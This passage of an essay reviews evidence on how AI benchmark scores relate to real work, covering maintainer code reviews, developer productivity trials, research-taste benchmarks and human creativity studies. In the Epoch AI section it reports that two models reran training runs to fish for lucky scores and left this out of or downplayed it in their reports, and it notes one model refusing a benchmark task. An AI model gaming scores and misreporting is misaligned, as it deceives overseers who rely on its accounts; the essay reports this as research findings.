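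Measuring how well an agent does real work is a bigger problem. A person usually chooses the agent's tasks, writes its instructions and corrects its output, so the result depends partly on how well that person does these things. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. Employers have trouble judging human workers in the same situations.

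AI companies have most of the relevant data. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies track how researchers divide their time, how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how people and AI compare in randomised trials. Chan and colleagues expect the trials to take much more effort than staff surveys or benchmarks, and accept that commercial secrecy may limit who sees some of the results. They also note that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI generates and prioritises research ideas. The closest thing to a measure of job performance in research is a shadow evaluation, in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at a question they have answered in an unpublished paper.

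### Code that passes its tests

It is easier to compare the automatic score for a piece of work with the opinion of the people who would have to use it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small study of this kind, in which METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, between 20 minutes and four hours. The agent could not see the maintainers' tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time.

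METR then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken.

The model's time horizon on benchmarks was a decent guide to whether the agent's code would work, but not to whether a maintainer could use it. METR had estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about an hour, and these tasks took people 1.3 hours on average, so a pass rate a little under 50% is what we would expect.

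The sample was small, and the projects had unusually strict standards. Even if 18% of the agent's submissions were good enough to merge, about one in twenty samples of 15 would contain no mergeable submissions.

METR (2026) later ran a larger study in which maintainers reviewed the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real software problems and the tests that came with their solutions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of those.

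Approval is an unreliable criterion, like the one in hiring studies. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% becomes 50%. The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, and their adjusted approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others failed to solve the problem or broke other code.

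The approval rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release.

Without the adjustment, maintainers approved about 21% of all attempts, if we assume with METR that they would have rejected everything that failed the tests. METR's figures then give a correlation of about 0.46 between passing the tests and getting approval. This isn't comparable with the 0.33 for work samples, because it relates two judgements of the same code, while a hiring study relates a test to different work done on the job.

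The agents could probably have done better in practice. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer whose change is rejected can usually revise it, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The automatic tests in these benchmarks can also be too harsh. OpenAI points out that they often check for one particular change and may therefore fail other solutions that work. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

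### Developers with and without AI

If benchmark scores carry over to real work, models that score well should make the people who use them more productive. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

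The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted larger savings, of 39% and 38%. But METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval of 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The 18 tasks behind METR's hand-reviewed submissions came from this trial, so those submissions help explain how such models could slow people down. Code that works but needs another half hour of tidying saves little time for a developer who already knows the project well.

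METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. AI now seemed to save time, although both intervals include zero:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
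| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, though such tasks would have raised the average speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some developers ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR now considers the data only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up.

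Benchmark scores and trial results moved in the same direction. METR's time horizon was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, which came out as the second trial began. But two trials aren't enough to estimate how much time a developer saves when the horizon doubles, especially since one was badly affected by which developers and tasks were left out.

### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

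METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found only a low correlation between the time people took and AI success when it tried its method on questions about videos.

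*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has agents do office and professional work on a simulated desktop. One task is to file an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, while new emails arrive that change what the claim should contain. The 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

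Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a checked version of the original benchmark but completes only 20.6% of the new tasks. Its partial score on the new tasks is 54.8%, so it often completes a good part of a task without finishing it. Someone who looked only at the older benchmark might have thought that AI had nearly mastered office software.

Longer tasks were harder for agents here too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and none longer than 163 minutes. The exceptions were mainly short tasks. Of the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can easily close a moving pop-up window, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be.

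These percentages depend on somewhat arbitrary cut-offs and on an average over five models, some much weaker than the best. There were also few easy tasks, with fewer than a third of the 108 taking an hour or less.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found an even weaker relationship between how long a task takes a human and whether a model succeeds at it. They collected more than 12,000 examples of text-based work from across the US economy, gave them to 41 language models, and had people with experience of the job rate the answers from 1 to 9. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and matched or exceeded an average worker 50% of the time.

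When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of a usable answer fell by 0.27. Mertens and colleagues calculated the same drop from METR's data and got 1.08. A tenfold increase in task length would lower a model's 60% success rate to about 53% with the first figure and 34% with the second. In scientific jobs, the drop was 0.24 and the success rate was 55%.

Such a flat slope makes a time horizon hard to interpret. Raising the success rate from 50% to 52% would double the 50% horizon, whereas at the steeper slope doubling it would take a rise from 50% to 58%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates. In their data, the length of task that models can do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but the success rates themselves rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

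Mertens and colleagues tested two explanations for why their results differ from METR's. METR's suite includes very short tasks that theirs lacks, but removing these only reduced METR's slope to 0.99. Workers' estimates of task length are also inaccurate, which would flatten the slope, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think a more likely explanation is that software problems with definite answers differ from most other work.

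The study's format may also be part of the reason. Everything the model needed had to fit in the prompt, and its answer could be no longer than 700 words. Few week-long jobs end in 700 words, so the longest tasks may have lost much of the work that makes them long. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may have hurt performance on long tasks, which would make the slope steeper. The format could also have made those tasks easier by removing the need to open files, keep track of earlier work or deal with other people.

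### What AI companies report

If high scores carried over fully to real work, AI companies should eventually progress faster, since they use their own models for research. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

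At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because AI may be helping to sustain a rate of progress that would otherwise have fallen. However, a steady index can't show what would have happened without AI, and an interview remark is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

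At Anthropic, the apparent effect of AI shrinks as the measure gets closer to research progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, brings together these figures:

| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, spring 2026 | 8 |
| Staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 (median) | 4 |
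| Kwa's estimate of output per researcher | About 2.5 |
| Overall pace of AI progress, April 2026 | "Well short of" 2 |

Kwa's estimate starts from a standard economic model in which researchers need both code and other work, such as thinking and writing. If coding used to take up a share β of their time, and they now produce M times as much code but no more of anything else, their output rises by a factor of

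U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8. In this model, extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If every unit of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double output.

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. METR's first trial suggested, very roughly, that developers with AI wrote 1.8 times as much code per task. Correcting for that would lower Kwa's estimate to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa says METR's staff now build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that shows the dependencies between a project's tasks.

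The overall pace of progress depends on computing power as well as researchers, so it should rise less than output per researcher. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power of 0.55. Multiplying output by 2.8 would then multiply the pace by about 1.8. Anthropic says AI has mostly sped up engineering execution and has had less effect on research judgement.

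Coding benchmarks are most relevant to the first row of the table. None of the figures comes from an experiment. The staff's estimates deserve particular caution because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

### Correlated skills in people and models

An employer could infer something about a person's other abilities even from a perfect measure of coding. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Work sample scores, for instance, correlate at about 0.32 with general cognitive ability. A test can therefore predict performance on parts of a job it doesn't include, although the GRE's weak correlation with research output suggests that this effect may be small for researchers.

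Employers also rely on abilities that nearly all applicants share, such as remembering yesterday's conversation or noticing that an email has changed the instructions. Employers don't test for these abilities, and because applicants barely differ in them, they hardly affect the correlations in hiring studies. An engineer still needs them to do the job, but an agent may lack one and still score very well on a coding test. In OSWorld 2.0, agents often missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked the user.

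One could reply that models' scores correlate too. Nguyen and Fithian gave each model a single ability score, and these scores almost reproduce METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index similarly combines many benchmarks into one scale. If a single number can summarise so many results, a model that does well on one set of tasks should usually do well on others.

The ability scores cover only software tasks, however, and both datasets include models from several years. Newer models are better at almost everything, so even unrelated skills correlate strongly. Children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies for the same reason, since both grow with age, and the correlation nearly disappears among children of the same age.

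Suppose, to take an invented example, that each of two benchmark scores is the sum of general progress and a separate skill, and that the separate skills are unrelated and have a variance of 1. The correlation between the scores is

r = variance of general progress / (variance of general progress + 1)

If general progress has a variance of 4 across models from several years, the correlation is 0.80. Among models released in the same few months, the variance might be only 0.25, which would lower the correlation to 0.20. A validity coefficient calculated across several years of models would have the same flaw, because it would be high for almost any benchmark that newer models do better on.

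OSWorld 2.0 suggests that models of similar age have different strengths. On tasks that need visual precision, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51, against 44 for Claude Opus 4.7. On tasks where the agent has to know when to ask the user something, GPT-5.5 scored 43 and Opus 4.7 scored 52, but there were only six of these tasks, so that difference could be chance. Overall, the leading Claude and GPT models scored well ahead of three cheaper ones. A general score therefore seems to be a fair guide to which models are much better than others, but a poor guide to whether any of them can do a particular job.

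Even if the same models did well on every benchmark, we wouldn't know whether they are good at work that no benchmark tests, such as deciding what to study.

### Training on similar tasks

People can practise for a test, but an AI company can train a model on an enormous number of similar, automatically scored problems. This may raise the model's test scores more than its job performance. Test scores might still rank models correctly if every company did this to the same extent.

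An agent with internet access may find a task's solution online even if it didn't see it in training. In METR's study of 18 tasks, the agent sometimes found the human solution this way, and METR had to exclude those runs.

Models have also improved at work that people judge, which is the best evidence that they haven't merely learned to do well on tests. Mertens and colleagues compared leading models from 2025 with those from the two previous years and found that success had risen by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most kinds of job. Maintainers also approved more of the newer models' code, although approval seems to have lagged behind test scores. Training on automatically scored tasks may therefore carry over to other work, but only in part.

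Companies can't train on benchmark tasks that are kept private, as most of METR's are, but they can train on similar ones. A high score on private tasks can therefore still reflect practice that the agent never got on the rest of the job.

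## Judging ideas and choosing experiments

An agent asked to make a script run faster has a goal chosen for it and can usually find out within minutes whether a change helped. Researchers often have to decide what to do without a given goal or quick feedback. Doing this well takes research taste, which several recent benchmarks try to measure separately from coding.

Research taste includes at least two skills. Judging proposals means reading descriptions of possible projects and deciding which deserve time and money. Choosing experiments means deciding what to try next once a project is under way, which depends on interpreting the last result correctly. Someone who is good at reviewing grant applications may be very bad at working out why an experiment failed. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) draws a similar distinction between strategic taste, picking a mountain to climb, and tactical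 taste, choosing how to climb it.

A short test can measure either skill if the designer holds the rest of the project fixed. To test how well someone judges ideas, the designer asks them to rank a set of written proposals, then compares the ranking with experts' opinions or with how the ideas later turned out. To test how well they choose experiments, the designer supplies the problem, a budget and a measure of success, and has someone else do the programming.

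### Research tasks for psychology applicants

Psychologists built tests like these for people half a century ago. Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, wanted something more realistic than the usual creativity puzzles but easier to compare than scientists' careers. They knew of no proper job analysis for scientists, so they relied on a 1949 study by Flanagan of incidents in 20 research laboratories. They developed four tests for people applying to graduate school in psychology:

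| Test | What the applicant does |
|---|---|
| Formulating Hypotheses | Suggests explanations for a finding, given a short description of the study and its main results |
| Evaluating Proposals | Criticises research proposals supposedly written by undergraduates |
| Solving Methodological Problems | Suggests ways around a difficulty in planning a study |
| Measuring Constructs | Suggests how to observe a trait, such as bigotry, without ratings or self-reports |

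In one Formulating Hypotheses problem, applicants learned that among 822 children, those who had weighed more at birth tended to have higher IQs. They listed every explanation they thought worth considering and marked the best.

Frederiksen and Ward worked with two assistants to list the kinds of answer people gave to each problem and rank them by quality. Their rankings agreed closely, although none of the problems had a single right answer. Scorers then matched each applicant's answers to the list. The quality scores included the average quality of an applicant's answers. Separate quantity scores counted all of an applicant's ideas, the unusual ones, and the ones that were both unusual and good.

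In October 1973, 3,586 applicants each tried two or three problems while taking the GRE admissions examinations. Frederiksen and Ward used the results to estimate how reliable a 45-minute test of six problems would be. Their lower estimate for the number of ideas in Formulating Hypotheses was 0.67. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of about 0.25 for a single problem, similar to that of a single task in the school and military tests. Counts of ideas that were both unusual and good were less reliable, with a lower estimate of 0.05 for the methodological problems.

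Frederiksen and Ward later sent the applicants questionnaires about their first year of graduate study. People with high quantity scores were more likely to have collaborated in research, published papers, and designed or maintained research apparatus. They also rated their own professional skills more highly. GRE scores predicted these outcomes less well, but they were better predictors of grades and the quality of the department a student attended.

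This is some of the best evidence that a short sample of research thinking can reveal something an ordinary examination misses. However, the accomplishments were self-reported and covered only one year, in which a student's chance of publishing depends heavily on the laboratory. People who write down many ideas may also tend to list many accomplishments. The number of ideas is also not obviously a measure of taste, and it would be useless for ranking language models, which can write hundreds of hypotheses in a few minutes.

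### Pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a task much like Evaluating Proposals. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred. One proposal is to study whether an AI system working under monitoring learns anything that would help it evade that monitoring.

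Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, the other researchers shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by using only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. They measured agreement with the two researchers in the other discussion pair, so persuasion during the discussion could not explain it.

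| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence only | 59% | 68% |

Neither step had much effect alone. Discussion may have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. The 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, though, so chance could have moved it by more than ten points.

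Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A few minutes of discussion is unlikely to settle either of these last two kinds of disagreement.

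For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Dropping different pairs to enforce the limit would have given estimates between 70% and 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

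The judges spent only 90 minutes alone on each batch of five questions, or six minutes per proposal, and another hour discussing the batch. Anyone about to spend four months on one of these projects would presumably read some of the earlier work first. The labels are therefore closer to confident first impressions than to considered verdicts, and more time might have changed some of them.

Models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and most were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, matching 60% of the labels with maximum reasoning effort and 48% with low effort, a difference of about 11 pairs. The full set of pairs is small, so each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

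Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Both the researchers and the models had been told to disregard this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, Fable 5 matched only about a quarter of the labels for the 18 pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs.

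A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that people could discuss and revise their judgements but models could not, and that people agreed better than chance only after doing so. A reply conceded both points but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort is a more principled way to let it think for longer. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but the 77% is still an estimate for researchers who have had help from a colleague, and a researcher working alone might not reach it.

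### Whether agreement measures taste

An agreement rate understates how good the judges are if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If researchers agree with each other 53% of the time, each would be right 62% of the time. Agreement of 68% would mean each is right 80% of the time, and agreement of 77% would mean 87%. On the same assumptions, a model that matches 60% of the labels picks the better proposal about 64% of the time, and a perfect judge would match only 87% of the labels.

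This calculation fails when researchers share a prejudice, because they can agree often and still be wrong. Hiring studies have the same problem. Klimoski and Strickland, for example, suspected that assessors and senior managers shared a stereotype of a good manager. Safety researchers from two closely connected organisations might also favour the same methods, and discussion and filtering could strengthen that bias along with their better judgements.

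A model could also score well by learning one person's preferences, since a single researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. When Baig and colleagues added examples of earlier judgements to the prompt, models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The alternative is to judge ideas by what happened to them. *TastyBench* ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months. Models then read short summaries of the ideas and predicted which of two would be more successful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 all did about equally badly. Mahajan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, and they consider citations a flawed measure. A useful idea from an obscure group may gather citations slowly.

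*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as the research communities on broad directions, but much worse on concrete approaches. A model with better taste than the field would do badly on this test, because its best proposals would be ones nobody had pursued.

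Agreement with experts is therefore evidence of taste only to the extent that their preferences predict which projects turn out well. Nobody has carried out the projects in TASTE to check this, and opinions of an idea can change once someone has tried it. A model with a high score could still give quick feedback on drafts in place of a good researcher, because it could reliably predict what that researcher would think. But a high score wouldn't show that the model could recognize a good idea that most researchers would reject.

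### Choosing the next experiment

The choice of an experiment is easier to check, because someone can run the experiment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, compares the next step a model proposed with the one a researcher had taken, but without running the model's step. The comparison used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. The model's step came out ahead 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 55% for Opus 4.6 and 59% for Opus 4.7.

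Those figures suggest that the models were slightly better than the researchers and improving, but the results depend on which moments Anthropic picked. A model will look good if many of those moments came just before the researcher wasted several hours. The model also only has to be right about one step, and nobody has to deal with the consequences of its suggestion for the rest of the project.

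*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) went further and ran the experiments. The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model or predicting people's preferences. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words, and a separate agent, called the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers should come from their choices and not their programming. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful GPU within a 120-hour limit.

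Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same Coder. They paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became that task's baseline.

The main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

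Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert's 40-hour attempt ends at a score the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model's 40-hour attempt ends at a score the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison was demanding in that it set the model's average over six attempts per task against the best of about three people. But the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ enormously between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone barely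 changes the result.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 15 months and show no sign of speeding up. These trends can coexist because extra computing usually brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose an expert scores 1 after 40 hours and each further doubling of computing would add 0.1. A Researcher with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it is 2.3 times as efficient, is ahead by log₂(2.3), or about 1.2 doublings, and would score about 1.12, which is 12% better than the expert.

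Some of the advantage also depends on having a clear score to aim at. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress, which is closer to how research usually works. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not done this harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them. With only four tasks, the drop could also be chance.

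Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people typically changed one thing at a time.

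Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the results of experiments, since knowing a result in advance saves the computing needed to get it. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts. To make errors comparable across tasks, they divided each one by the typical change between earlier results. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.21, because training and scoring vary randomly. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures.

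### Inventing a training method

An October 2026 test by Epoch AI was much less flattering. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU hours to invent a new post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

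Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over an existing method, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for the extra time, the figure was 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. The best experts in TasteVal instead repeated runs to find out how much of an apparent gain was noise.

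These results don't contradict Jaffe and Sherburn's, because the two tests use very different standards. TasteVal compares a model with people who have the same 40 hours of computing, while Epoch AI's test compares it with a published success. Many researchers try to invent training methods, and most of their attempts never lead to a paper that others want to match. Epoch AI did not compare the agents with experts who had the same resources and starting point, so we don't know how close a typical expert would have come to SDPO.

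The tasks also call for different kinds of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, and 72% of them combined existing techniques. Both people and models did well in TasteVal by choosing, combining and adjusting known methods. That is most of what researchers do in a week, but it was not enough to match SDPO.

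The contrast looks larger than it is because TasteVal's headline number measures speed, while Epoch AI's measures how far the agents got. A Researcher who works twice as efficiently as an expert may still finish only slightly ahead, as in the invented example above. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) also measures how far agents get, but against the best possible score. Its 45 AI research tasks also require agents to choose experiments and interpret the results. On average, the strongest agent, based on GPT-6.2 Astra, closes 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score. Since a perfect score may be impossible for anyone to reach, that number doesn't show whether the agent is better or worse than a person.

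The models differed as well. Epoch AI's main test used Sol and Fable 5, which are older than Opus 5.5, because newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. The test also covered only one invention, and another might have suited the agents better. TasteVal is broader but still small, with eight tasks.

A lack of ideas was only part of what held the agents back. Epoch AI also tried two newer models that appeared to remember the paper, and neither matched its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. A researcher who knew that a method had worked for someone else would normally suspect a mistake in the implementation before giving up on the method. In TasteVal, Fable 5.1 reached a multiplier of about 1.7 on tasks where a separate agent handled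 the code and a reliable score was usually available within minutes.

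## Choosing which problem to work on

Owen and Bye told their agents to invent a post-training method, so the agents never had to decide whether that was a good use of 3,000 GPU hours. Someone who sets a research task has already judged that the question is important, that earlier work has made it answerable, and that the available time and equipment are enough to answer it. Benchmark designers often check these judgments. Every RE-Bench task, for example, has a reference solution, which shows that a score much better than the starting one is possible.

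A good choice of problem can even count as a failure on a fixed task. Hayes (1990), in *Cognitive Processes in Creativity*, gives the example of Ivan Pavlov, who was studying how dogs salivate with food in their mouths. The dogs eventually began to salivate before the food arrived, which spoiled the experiment. Against the advice of colleagues, Pavlov dropped the original question to find out why, and so discovered the conditioned reflex. A benchmark that measured progress on the original question would have given Pavlov a low score.

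### Art students and 27 objects

The best-known study that observed people choosing a problem took place at an art school in Chicago. *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014) reprints the 1971 report, which Csikszentmihalyi wrote with Jacob Getzels. The report distinguishes presented problems, which someone else has formulated, from discovered problems, which people must formulate themselves.

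Thirty-one male students came one at a time to a studio where a table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book and a velvet hat. Each student arranged any objects he liked on a second table and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer recorded what each student did before he started to draw. Five artists and critics, who did not know the students' identities, later rated the drawings.

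| Behaviour before drawing | Correlation with originality | Correlation with craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects touched | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Choosing objects that few other students used | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Examining objects and experimenting with them | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| All three combined | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Students who explored more before drawing tended to make more original drawings, and the link between exploration and technical skill was weaker. The ratings were not very reliable. For originality, a single judge's ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and the average of five judges' ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.69 by the Spearman-Brown formula. With perfectly reliable ratings, the correlation of 0.54 between exploration and originality would have been about 0.65. But with only 31 students, the 95% confidence interval for the original correlation runs from 0.23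 to 0.75.

Later accounts make the result sound clearer than it was. In the introduction to the 2014 collection, Csikszentmihalyi recalls that experts preferred drawings whose final form was unrecognisable in the first strokes. In the 1971 data, however, the share of drawing time that passed before the final structure appeared had a correlation of 0.08 with originality. Originality correlated much more strongly, at 0.61, with a score for how far students departed from the objects in front of them, for example by moving things around on the paper or adding things that weren't there.

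### The students' careers

Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* reports that those who had explored most were far more successful, as judged by gallery shows, sales and similar measures. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that about half of all the students had stopped making art, which would mean that only five or six of the other 16 had left. That difference is large, but it would have been much smaller if a few students had made different career decisions.

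Eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students from the wider study were working in real estate or remodelling old houses, and one was a plumbing contractor. The women had outscored the men on the researchers' creativity tests, and their teachers had thought them more promising. Yet none of the women was known professionally as an artist, while at least six of the men were becoming established. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that recognition depends heavily on the people who decide which work counts. Career success is therefore a flawed measure of how well people choose problems, just as supervisors' ratings are a flawed measure of job performance.

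Other studies have found a weaker relationship. *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding* (Abdulla, 2016) combined 40 studies that measured both problem finding and creativity. The average correlation was 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.32. A correlation of 0.22 means that someone in the top half for problem finding has about a 57% chance of being in the top half for creativity. The published version, *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2018), reports 6,649 participants, from children to adults. Abdulla also describes a 1976 study by Bouchard and Drauden that used a similar method to the Chicago study but found a negative rather than positive relationship between how people formulated a problem and how they solved it.

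The Chicago study suggests that a short task can reveal something about problem selection if participants choose the problem themselves. But such a task needs human judges, and in Chicago even experts often disagreed about which drawings were original. An eight-hour optimisation task reveals little about problem selection because the goal is fixed, and making the task longer would not change that.

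It is less clear how far this applies outside art. An art student could see every object on the table and start again within minutes, while a researcher may spend months on a chosen question and has to know what others have tried. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels left open whether the relationship would hold in mathematics or science.

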